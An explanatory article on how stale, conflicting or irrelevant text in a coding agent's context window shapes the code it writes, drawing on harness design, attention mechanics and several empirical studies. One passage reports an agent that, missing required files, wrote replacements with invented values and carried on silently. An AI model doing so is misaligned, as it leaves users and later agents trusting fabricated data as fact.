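# How the contents of a coding agent's context window steer its work, and how stale or irrelevant files derail it

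## What does a coding agent's context window contain?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two examples. The model's information about a project comes either from its training, which ended before the task began, or from its context, which is the text that the surrounding software gives it. The context contains the user's request, source files, search results, error messages, the agent's own earlier messages and standing instructions that may be months old. The model generates each word based on all of this text, so an old or wrong line can change the code it writes, even if nobody meant the line to still apply.

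### Tokens, window and harness

Models read and write text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words split into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters for Gemini models, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 English words.

The context window is all the text a model can use when it writes its next token, up to a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* points out that the limit covers the answer as well as the input. Tool definitions, images and the model's preliminary reasoning also count towards it.

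Context windows are now large. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens in Claude Code for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5; the older Sonnet 4.5 has 200,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input and up to 128,000 output. The software directory TrustList gives the same figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra*, its entry for the model that followed in November 2026, and its *Gemini 4 Neon* entry cites a Google page for a window of one million tokens. By Google's ratio of tokens to words, one million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words.

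The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the contents of this window, runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the Codex harness works. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of rounds.

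### One session, step by step

Much of a coding agent's prompt comes before the user's task. In Codex, the prompt starts with the system message, followed by the definitions of the available tools and then instructions specific to the model. It then includes a description of what the agent may access on the user's machine, any settings the user has added, the instruction files, and the working directory, followed by the task. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

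Developers record build commands and coding conventions in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that both harnesses deliver this file inside a user message. The project's code enters the context only when the agent opens a file, and it arrives as tool output, which models are trained to rank below instructions.

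Anthropic's *Explore the context window* works through a Claude Code session with representative token counts. In the session, a user asks for a fix to an "unauthorised" error that people get after the system renews their login. The table groups Anthropic's counts, and the last column adds them up.

| Step | What enters the window | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Start-up | System prompt | 4,200 | 4,200 |
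| Start-up | The agent's notes from earlier sessions | 680 | 4,880 |
| Start-up | Environment details, tool names, descriptions of optional skills | 850 | 5,730 |
| Start-up | Two CLAUDE.md files, the user's own and the project's | 2,120 | 7,850 |
| Task | The user's request | 45 | 7,895 |
| Reading | Four source files, plus two rule files that load with them | 7,570 | 15,465 |
| Search | Every place the code mentions `refreshToken` | 600 | 16,065 |
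| Diagnosis | The agent's explanation of the bug | 800 | 16,865 |
| Edits | Changes to two files, with a formatter's reports | 1,220 | 18,085 |
| Test run | Output of the test suite | 1,200 | 19,285 |
| Close | The agent's summary for the user | 400 | 19,685 |

The user typed 45 of these nearly 20,000 tokens. About 40% of the total was in the window before the user typed anything. Most of the rest came from files and commands, and little of that appears on the user's screen. For example, when the agent opens the main login file, the terminal shows one line, but 2,400 tokens go into the window. To see what the window contains, the user has to request a breakdown, which Claude Code prints with the command `/context`.

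The running total never falls. When the agent edits the login file, the harness adds a record of the change to the window and leaves the copy that the agent read earlier as it was. The model has to combine the two to know what the file says now.

Developers build harnesses this way on purpose. Bolin notes that each Codex prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on that part. This reuse, called prompt caching, works only if the earlier text stays the same, so Codex avoids rewriting earlier messages even when they have become false. If the working directory changes during a session, the harness adds a message with the new directory and leaves the old one in place. Caching reduces the computation needed to process old text, but the text still takes up room in the window and the model still conditions on it.

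### Peak context and cumulative input

Since the harness sends the whole transcript with every request, the total text sent over a session is much larger than the amount in the window at any one time. If the agent in Anthropic's example makes one tool call at a time, it needs nine requests to finish the fix. Their inputs add up to about 130,000 tokens, although the window never holds as many as 20,000. The agent opens the login file first, so all eight later requests include it.

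*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) measured cumulative input and peak context, the most text in front of the model at any one moment, in real runs. Six configurations (Claude Code with four models, Codex CLI, and the harness opencode with the model GLM-5.2) each ran three sizes of task eight times, and all 144 runs passed every test. Peak context differed only 1.8-fold between the smallest and the largest case, while cumulative input differed 12.8-fold, from 293,882 tokens to 3,752,134.

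Nearly all of that gap comes from the number of rounds, because each round resends the conversation. The configuration that used the fewest tokens finished in five tool calls, while the one that used the most took seventy-nine. Dividing total tokens by tool calls gives roughly 59,000 tokens per call for the first and 47,000 for the second, so their context windows were similar in size. The model's reasoning accounts for almost none of the gap, at most 0.46% of input.

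These counts don't show what each configuration costs, because most of every total is cached text. Providers bill cached text at far lower rates than fresh input, each by its own rules. Ranking the configurations by uncached input alone gives a different order.

The extra rounds did not produce better information either. Mohammadi and colleagues reran five of the configurations after removing half, or all, of the eight facts that the task depended on. Every configuration's score fell by the corresponding share, to within three percentage points, however many tokens it used. With all eight facts present, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus both reached a perfect result, but Haiku used 5,730,807 tokens and Opus used 459,122. In this experiment, the outcome depended on whether the needed facts were in the window, not on how many tokens went through it.

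The number of rounds also matters when a passage is stale or misleading, because text the agent reads in the first minute is in its context again for each later decision. A run of seventy-nine tool calls can include many of them.

### How text leaves the window

Harnesses shorten an overlong session mainly through compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Codex and Claude Code both do this automatically near a set limit, and users can also trigger it by hand. In Anthropic's example, the window holds 22,225 tokens after the login fix and a second request. Compaction reduces that to about 9,100 tokens, consisting of most of the start-up material, reloaded in full, and a summary that the example sets at 12% of the conversation's length. The summary keeps the user's requests, the files the agent examined with some important snippets, the errors it met and the work still to do, but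 not the full tool outputs.

Right after compaction, according to Anthropic, Claude Code re-reads up to five of the most recently modified files that the agent had read or edited, but restores only the path of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. It also reloads the CLAUDE.md in the project's root folder in full. It does not reload rules that were loaded alongside particular files, so these remain only as far as the summary covers them. A source file may therefore drop out of the context during a long session, while the root CLAUDE.md, including any mistakes in it, returns after every compaction and at the start of every new session.

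Harnesses can also keep material out of the main context window by letting the agent give part of its task to a subagent, a second agent with its own window. For the second request in Anthropic's example, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files on session timeouts, and only its 420-token result enters the main window.

But this separation can keep a user's corrections from reaching a subagent. A general-purpose subagent in Claude Code loads its own copy of the project's CLAUDE.md but not the conversation so far. If that file contains an error that the user has corrected only in the chat, the subagent gets the error but not the correction, unless the main agent includes the correction in the task it writes. Mohammadi and colleagues call this kind of loss a handoff gap, in which the first agent has a current fact but the agent that needs it never receives it.

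An agent with a million-token window can work for a long time before it needs either mechanism. The login fix would take up about 2% of that window. A bigger window lets an agent keep more of what it needs, but material it doesn't need also stays longer.

### Four kinds of troublesome content

Text is stale if it was once correct but a later change made it wrong. Xu and Wu describe a case at Supabase, an open-source database platform. For 13 days after its developers moved the dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces, a guidance file for agents still described the dashboard as a React 18 project and included an instruction to skip the newer patterns. Text can also become stale within a session. Mohammadi and colleagues use the term "stale read" for cases where one agent reads a file, another changes it, and the first then edits from its old copy.

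Content conflicts when two passages give different answers to the same question. For example, an instruction file may ask for progress messages with `print` while every module in the project uses `logging`. Often one passage is stale, but a conflict can also arise when a team adopts a written standard that its working code has never followed. Computer memory has a mechanism for marking a stored copy as out of date, but, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out, repository text does not. A written migration rule and an old implementation can therefore disagree, with no marker to show the agent which is current. Such conflicts have become more pressing with newer models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, and strongly recommends that users audit them.

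The context window may also contain correct material that is irrelevant to the task, such as the transcript of yesterday's work on an unrelated bug. Researchers call irrelevant text a distractor when it resembles what the task needs, for example a function with nearly the right name in a different part of the program.

The agent itself produces the remaining kind of trouble. In the session above, its diagnosis of the login bug took 800 tokens. If the diagnosis had been wrong, those 800 tokens would still have been in the window during both edits and the test run. The agent can also add invented material. In one run, Mohammadi and colleagues deleted all eight files holding values the task required, and the agent wrote eight replacements with made-up values and carried on. Any agent that later opens one of those files receives the guess as ordinary tool output, with nothing to distinguish it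 from a fact.

The term "context rot" has two meanings in the literature. Anthropic's *Context windows* uses it for a decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows, regardless of their content. The other meaning is the drift of instruction files away from the code they describe. Xu and Wu report that when Treude and Baltes looked for this drift in 356 public repositories, a consistency checker flagged 23.0% of them for instruction files that refer to code that no longer exists. "Loss of accuracy with length" and "stale instruction files" are clearer names, and the two problems can occur separately. For example, a three-line CLAUDE.md can be out of date in an almost empty window, and deleting old conversation will not update the file.

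## How does text in the context change what the model writes next?

Stale, conflicting, irrelevant and mistaken text all affect an agent's code in the same way: they change the probabilities of the tokens that the model might write next. A language model takes the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". The software that runs the model picks a token from this distribution, usually one of the most likely. It then appends the token to the sequence and repeats the computation for the next position.

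Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes the probabilities of the next token from the context. The parameters stay fixed during a session, so only the tokens in the context can change those probabilities. Other tokens in the context, such as a comment that marks a function as deprecated, are the model's only evidence that a passage is obsolete.

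Suppose a project has replaced its function `fetch_user` with `load_account`, and the agent reaches a line that needs the function. If the context window contains only new code, the model might give `load` nearly all the probability. If an old file raises the probability of `fetch` to 3%, the agent will still usually write the right name. But if it had to write the name in twenty places and the choices were independent, the chance of at least one old name would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The choices aren't independent, because each name the agent writes becomes part of the context for the next.

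### How attention carries information forward

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a list of numbers (a vector) and update that vector layer by layer. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. Each layer has several attention heads, which run the same calculation with different learned parameters.

A head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point to decide how much weight each one gets. The values hold the information that it passes on. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The head divides each dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, and then applies the softmax function, which turns any set of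 scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₗ exp(q·kₗ / √d)

output = Σⱼ (weight of token j) × vⱼ

In this example with invented numbers, the current token's query is (2, 2, 0, 0), so d is 4 and √d is 2. For brevity, the table covers only three earlier tokens and omits the weight that the current token gives to itself.

| Earlier token | Key | q·k | q·k ÷ 2 | exp | Weight | Value |
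|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| In the old code | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| In the new code | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| In an unrelated comment | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |

The output is (0.665, 0.245). If the first entry favours `fetch` and the second favours `load`, this head pushes the model towards `fetch`, the old name. Without the old code, the other two weights become 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is (0, 0.731), so the influence of the new code has about tripled even though the code itself is the same.

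The effect of a passage depends on what else is in the window, because passages compete for the model's attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it did not attend to others. This competition can also spread attention thinly over a long input.

The model adds each head's output to the current token's vector, and later layers use the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

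### Induction heads

Some heads copy tokens from earlier in the context. Suppose an old file contains `db.fetch_user(id)`, and the agent has just written `db.` (treated here as one token) in a new file. In an early layer, one head adds a record of the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for `fetch` shows that it follows `db.`. In a later layer, a second head compares the new `db.` with these records, finds a match at `fetch`, and raises the logit of `fetch`. The second head is called an induction head, after the inference that what followed `db.` once will follow it again.

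*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by how they behave on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must make that token more likely. Since this works for any pair of tokens, a model can copy names it never saw in training. This helps a coding agent use a project's private function names, but it works just as well on names the project has abandoned.

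Copying helps a model in training because text often repeats itself. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives the phrase `public static void` in Java code as an example. In the paper's training data of 41.7 billion tokens, a model could predict 31.7% of tokens by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens in the same stretch of text and copying the second.

Kamath and colleagues traced the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The attention heads responsible matched on whether a token was a name and whether it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle signal from "Sally" in these heads' matching step, the model stopped copying and predicted generic names for aunts.

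The match doesn't have to be exact. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined more heads in the same model and found that those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one head connected "gleam" with the line break after "dream", apparently because the words share a vowel sound, and this made a line break more likely. Other heads matched words across languages, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. After finding a loose match, these heads still copied the way a literal induction head does. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) draws a related distinction between heads that copy tokens verbatim and heads that copy meanings, which a model needs for tasks such as translation.

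If loose matching works the same way in code, a model could base a new handler for refunds on an old handler for orders, even though the two share few names. Luger and colleagues did not test that.

### Copying is only part of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its context without any change to its parameters. Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that induction heads account for most of it. They studied 34 models throughout training and saw induction heads form in a short period early on, just as in-context learning improved sharply. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when in-context learning improved. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

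Their measure was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A more common measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model solves a new case after seeing a few solved ones in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads and found that the two measures depend on different heads. The combined output of function-vector heads represents the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the antonym". If researchers add this output to a prompt with no examples, the model can still perform the task.

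Yin and Steinhardt disabled each type of head in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Because some heads have both properties, they left the strongest heads of the other type intact. In models above one billion parameters, losing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as losing random heads did. Losing function-vector heads reduced it a lot, and the gap grew with model size. On the older measure, losing induction heads did more harm in all but the smallest models. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, which may be why the original hypothesis seemed plausible.

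Şahin and colleagues then tested whether a model has to learn copying before it can infer new answers from examples. They trained a one-billion-parameter model that got no credit for tokens it could have predicted by copying. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. On 34 tasks that ask for a new answer, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China, it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers made sure that the right answer never appeared among the examples, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, apparently because the normal model had been copying some of its answers.

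Induction heads still matter for few-shot tasks in some model designs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studies models that either duplicate blocks of layers during training or run the same block several times. In the paper's main comparison of three-billion-parameter models, these designs relied more on induction heads than a standard model did, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens.

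An old file can thus influence an agent both by supplying specific names to copy and by showing what kind of code is expected in the project. Updating the names with search-and-replace would remove only the first influence.

### In-context learning as inference about the document

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the second influence to what models learn from ordinary documents. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model predicts the rest better if it works out early what kind of document it is reading. When the model later gets a prompt with examples, it infers what they have in common and continues accordingly. On this account, a coding agent that has read several old files infers that the project uses the old pattern and continues in that pattern.

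Bayes' rule updates the odds of one hypothesis against another by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how much more probable that evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives the new pattern 4 to 1 odds over the old one before it reads any of the project's code. Also suppose that each example of the old pattern is five times as likely to appear in a project where new code should follow the old pattern as in one where it should follow the new.

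| Old examples in the window | Odds, old to new | Probability of the old pattern |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 6.25 to 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 31.25 to 1 | 97% |

If each example of the old pattern multiplies the odds in its favor by 5, three examples shift the odds from 4 to 1 for the new pattern to about 31 to 1 for the old one (5 × 5 × 5 ÷ 4).

Real models add up evidence more slowly than this. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, up to 128 examples of answers from a persona that it would not normally adopt, such as a narcissist. They then measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same way. For N examples, the part of their formula that concerns the context is

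log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is a discount for repetition. Their full model also covers direct changes to the network's internal activity. Its predictions for data that they had held back correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

With α at zero, the formula gives the table above. If α were 0.5 (another invented value), three examples would count as only 1.7, and the odds for the old pattern would be about 4 to 1 instead of 31 to 1. Reaching 31 to 1 would take nine examples. The curve is also S-shaped, so behaviour changes little at first, then switches quickly, then levels off. One more old file may therefore change behaviour a lot or hardly at all, depending on how close the odds already are to even.

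Some examples also influence the model more than others. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the task representation that a model forms from three to ten examples, mostly using a two-billion-parameter model. To a good approximation, this representation was a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples. Later examples tended to have more weight in ordinary prompts. When some examples fitted two rules and others fitted only one, the model attended more to the unambiguous ones, and more still when it could interpret each example in light of earlier ones. Likewise, a line of code that looks the same under the old and new versions of a library should give the model little evidence of which version the project uses.

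Some parts of a model work against the pattern in the examples. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some of the attention heads most sensitive to the examples' answers systematically oppose the correct prediction. The paper tested three small open models from the Pythia family.

Ten old files in a coding agent's context window may all be copies of one original, in which case they are not ten independent pieces of evidence about how new code should be written. A single comment such as "do not use this function in new code" could outweigh all of them. Where the agent encounters old code can also matter more than the number of examples.

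### Context against parametric memory

The default odds in the illustration stand for parametric memory, which is what the model knows from training. For a popular library, the training data can include thousands of examples of an interface that has since changed. The context may then conflict with the model's parametric memory.

Researchers usually study such conflicts with simple facts. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks what the capital is. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran tests of this kind on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models answered from memory more often, partly because the smaller ones had never learned some of the facts. But how often a model did so also depended on the prompt's wording. In one 14-billion-parameter model, rephrasing the question changed the share of memorised answers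 by up to 95 percentage points. Expanding the false statement into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow the context.

More recent commercial models follow a lone false statement almost every time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false statement before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer in 99.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the false statement, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and all five models tested followed it less often on well-known subjects. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced the rates much further, to between 6% and 71%.

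These prompts gave the models little reason to doubt the sentence, and the models could answer by repeating the false claim. Programming requires more than repeating an answer from the prompt. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between context and memory have little effect on tasks that need hardly any knowledge, but substantially impair performance on tasks that need a lot. Writing code for a changed library probably needs a lot. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) sets up this case by documenting the updated interface in the prompt, while the model's parameters may encode the outdated one.

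Mohammadi and colleagues tested both sources of knowledge on code. They invented four libraries, so the models could not remember them, and asked the models to migrate code from version 1 to version 2. With only a description of the task, none of 154 trials produced a complete migration. With the rules and source files in the prompt, 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. So models can follow an unfamiliar interface well when they remember no older version of it.

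They also used Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, which models know from training. When the models worked from memory, without access to the project, most trials passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed the library and its parts (`BaseModel` became `RexBase`, for example), 66 of 70 trials across seven model families passed the same 24 tests, which covered general application code. The tests that depended on the renamed rules failed.

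In a further experiment of 52 trials, Mohammadi and colleagues renamed 5, 10 or 19 symbols (names of functions, classes and the like) and checked whether the agent used only the new name for each, only the old name, both, or a name it had invented. The last column below is 100% minus the two figures they reported.

| Symbols renamed | Only the new name | Old and new names mixed | Only the old name, or an invented one |
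|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 30% | 8% | 62% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| 19 | 18% | 39% | 43% |

Invented names appeared only when more than five symbols had changed, so the 62% in the first row consists entirely of old names. With few changes, the agent mostly used the old names. With more changes, it used only old names less often, but much of that drop came from mixing names. A mixed file can be harder to repair than one that uses only old names, since it may import a class under one name and use it under another.

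The rise in mixing from 8% to 35% is large, but the fall in correct use from 30% to 18% is less certain. Mohammadi and colleagues do not say which models were tested or how the 52 trials were divided among the three levels, so differences in the models or symbols tested at each level could account for some of the change.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated a false answer to a trivia question 99% of the time, while the agents in the renaming experiment used a new name correctly at most 30% of the time. One likely reason is that the trivia question involves a single choice, with the contradicting sentence right beside it, while a migration involves many choices. Most of the surrounding code in a migration still looks like the familiar library, which makes the model more likely to write the familiar names. Each old name the agent writes is then in its context when it makes the next choice. Nobody has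 tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with the results for invented libraries, where the models had no familiar names to fall back on.

### From small models to coding agents

In a model of any size, each token depends on the earlier ones, because that is how the model computes its output. The evidence about particular mechanisms is much stronger for small models. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Later work on few-shot accuracy has weakened that claim.

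Copying itself has held up better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the copying mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same core principle. Some of that complexity already appears in small models. In the main test of *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the five heads that standard methods identify as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of the model's gain from copying. Disabling the whole group of heads they belonged to removed nearly all of that gain. This second result held in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

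Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to stop it from copying one name. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to a token, others in later layers take over. Luger and colleagues report that a head's behavior on a narrow test rarely matches its behavior across ordinary text. Both studies used short passages, whereas a coding agent may work through hundreds of thousands of tokens and write out its reasoning before it edits.

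That reasoning makes it harder to tell why an agent repeated an old pattern, because the finished code looks the same whether induction heads copied the pattern, the model inferred that the project prefers it, or the agent noticed both versions and chose to match the surrounding code, which is often what a maintainer wants.

The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant can also shift the balance between context and memory, in either direction. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it reduced the share of memorised answers by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 family, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral 3. Determining how a particular coding agent will treat old code therefore requires experiments on that agent, not just results from a base model or another company's assistant.

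## Why does an agent copy superseded code left in a repository?

A coding agent that extends a program looks for existing code to imitate, and maintainers usually want it to. This causes trouble when the agent finds code that the project has replaced or abandoned, and nothing in the file marks it as obsolete.

### A constructed example

This example is fictional, but every step follows from how Django, a Python web framework, handles databases. An online shop keeps its orders in a database table. Developers change the table's structure through migrations, which are numbered files that Django runs in order, and each database records which migrations have been applied. Two years ago, a developer wrote migration 0014, which uses a line of SQL to add a column called `region_code`. The team decided against the column before the file reached production, the live database that serves customers.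 By then, other migrations depended on 0014, so an engineer left the file in place and ran `migrate --fake` in production, which marks a migration as run without running it. When a user reported this behavior as a bug, Django's developers closed the report because the behavior is intended.

The shop now asks a coding agent to add a delivery zone to every order.

| Step | What happens | What could have caught the problem |
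|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | The engineer marks 0014 as applied in production and leaves the file as it is | Removing the SQL from the file, or adding a comment that production never ran it |
| Search | The agent looks for code about regions and opens 0014, which adds `region_code` | Checking the model class, Django's description of the table in Python, which has no such field |
| Edit | The agent writes migration 0032, which adds `delivery_zone` and fills it from `region_code` | Listing the columns of the production table |
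| Test | Django builds a test database by running migrations 0001 to 0032. Since 0014 really runs there, the column exists and all tests pass | Running 0032 on a copy of production's structure |
| Review | A reviewer sees a short migration and a clean test run | Asking which code writes values to `region_code` (none does) |
| Deployment | Django skips 0014, because production lists it as applied, and runs 0032, which fails on the missing column | A rehearsal on a recent copy of production |

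If the agent uses Django to list the migrations applied in production, the result wrongly includes 0014 because Django reads the same list. The agent can discover that the column is missing only by inspecting the table itself.

The tests miss the problem because Django builds their database from the same files that misled the agent. Some developers switch migrations off during tests, a workaround one of them described in the forum thread *Migrations in Django 1.7 make unit testing models harder*. That wouldn't help here, because Django would create the test tables directly from the model classes and never run 0032.

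Atlas (2026), which makes a tool for managing database changes, points out that a repository records how a database's structure developed but not its current state in production. It advises having the agent edit a description of the desired structure and letting the tool compute the migration. But the tool works out each version of the structure by replaying the migration files, so it would also have to compare the result with the live database to detect a migration that production had skipped.

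### Documented cases

There appears to be no controlled study of abandoned migration files, and no published incident that closely matches this example. The nearest real case comes from a developer who writes as mdproctor and uses coding agents across a group of related repositories. The project had moved its protocols (written working procedures) from a directory in one repository to a new repository. For weeks afterwards, agents kept adding protocols to the old directory, and nothing raised an error because the directory still existed. The developer discovered the problem by comparing the two locations, which held 86 and 197 files. The fix was to delete the old directory, update 27 references to it in the main platform document and remove the remaining references from eight other files. The developer concluded that a migration is incomplete until the old destination no longer exists.

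The platform document still contained an instruction to put protocols in the old directory, and the agents may simply have followed it. This case therefore doesn't show that the old files themselves led the agents to add new ones there.

In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described a better-known case, a dispute over a series of outages on Amazon's retail site. The Financial Times had seen an internal document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and a later version without that phrase. Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames the scale of the outage on its own systems, which let a user error spread further than it should have. By Amazon's account, stale text contributed to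 a production failure, but the text was documentation rather than code, and a person acted on the tool's advice.

An agent can also write outdated code because its model learned that code in training. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) gives the example of a retired command-line tool with ten years of training material, compared with six months for its replacement. Deleting old files from the project would not change what the model learned. Therefore, to tell whether old code in a repository influenced an agent, researchers have to know what the agent would have written without it.

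### What agents do with and without examples

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured this in 5,625 trials. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. Most trials used a small web application for managing tasks and projects. It had six endpoints (functions that answer web requests), each in its own file. Three created, updated and listed tasks, and the other three did the same for projects. The agents had to add an endpoint that returns a single task.

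The researchers picked six details that a programmer could reasonably write in two ways, such as returning a task's ID as the number `1` or the string `"1"`. Hidden tests accepted both versions, so the agents' choices reflected only their preferences. The researchers ran every combination of agent, detail and condition 15 times, each on a fresh copy of the repository.

With all six endpoints removed, the four agents made the same choice on every detail in 359 of 360 runs. These defaults were the most direct solutions, such as a numeric ID or an error returned immediately. When all six endpoints were present and used the opposite pattern, the agents followed the existing code, also in 359 of 360 runs. For instance, the agents used a lookup table to turn priority codes into labels in 59 of 60 runs without examples, but in none of the 60 runs where every endpoint used a chain of `if` statements.

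The task description partly explains the near-total reversal. In the runs with existing endpoints, it asked the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, as many projects' contribution guidelines do, so an agent that ignored a unanimous convention would have been disobeying the user. The conditions in which the existing files disagreed are more informative, because the request did not specify which convention to follow.

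### Nearby files outweigh distant ones

Zhu and colleagues varied how many files used a given pattern and where those files were. They call the three task endpoints "local", because the new endpoint also deals with tasks, and the three project endpoints "siblings". The table below combines the four agents' runs, and each count is out of 60, or 59 in the first cell. All the other existing endpoints used the opposite pattern.

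| Detail | Agents' default | Pattern under test | 1 local file | 2 local files | 3 local files | 3 sibling files |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Task ID | Number | String | 13 | 49 | 60 | 0 |
| Field name | `project_id` | `projectId` | 7 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| Response | Plain object | Object under a `data` key | 0 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
| True-or-false field | `completed` | `is_completed` | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
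| Error handling | Return a 404 directly | Raise an error for a central handler | 27 | 42 | 60 | 6 |
| Priority labels | Lookup table | Lookup table | 27 | 43 | 60 | 7 |
| All | | | 74 (21%) | 175 (49%) | 347 (96%) | 13 (4%) |

The pooled percentages slightly overstate the effect of one or two files because they include priority labels, where agents prefer the tested pattern anyway. Without priority labels, adoption is 16% with one local file, 44% with two and 96% with three.

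Agents followed the three local files in 347 of 360 runs and the three sibling files in only 13. For the priority labels, agents usually followed the `if` chains in three local files even when all three sibling files used a lookup table, which was also the agents' own default.

Sonnet chose an ID format in 45 runs where at least one sibling file used strings, and it followed the task files every time. It did not simply overlook the sibling files. The project files were in its context in all 45 runs, and in 22 of them it explicitly discussed the conflicting formats.

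Suppose a team is modernising its code one part at a time, and has converted all the project endpoints to a new pattern but not the task endpoints. An agent that adds a task endpoint will almost always use the old pattern, even if it has read the new one. That may be right, because users of the task endpoints probably expect them to behave alike, but it also gives the team one more file to convert.

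Sibling files did have some influence when they agreed with the local ones. When three local files wrapped the response in a `data` key, Sonnet used the wrapper in 8 of 15 runs and Opus in 9. When the sibling files used the wrapper too, both agents used it in all 15 runs.

Influence rose in jumps as the number of files increased. GPT-6 Sol returned string IDs in 1 of 15 runs with one supporting file and in 14 of 15 with two. For the true-or-false field, two files had almost no effect on any agent, but with three, every run used the new name. These jumps resemble the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues found for examples in a prompt, although the pattern is hard to make out with only three files.

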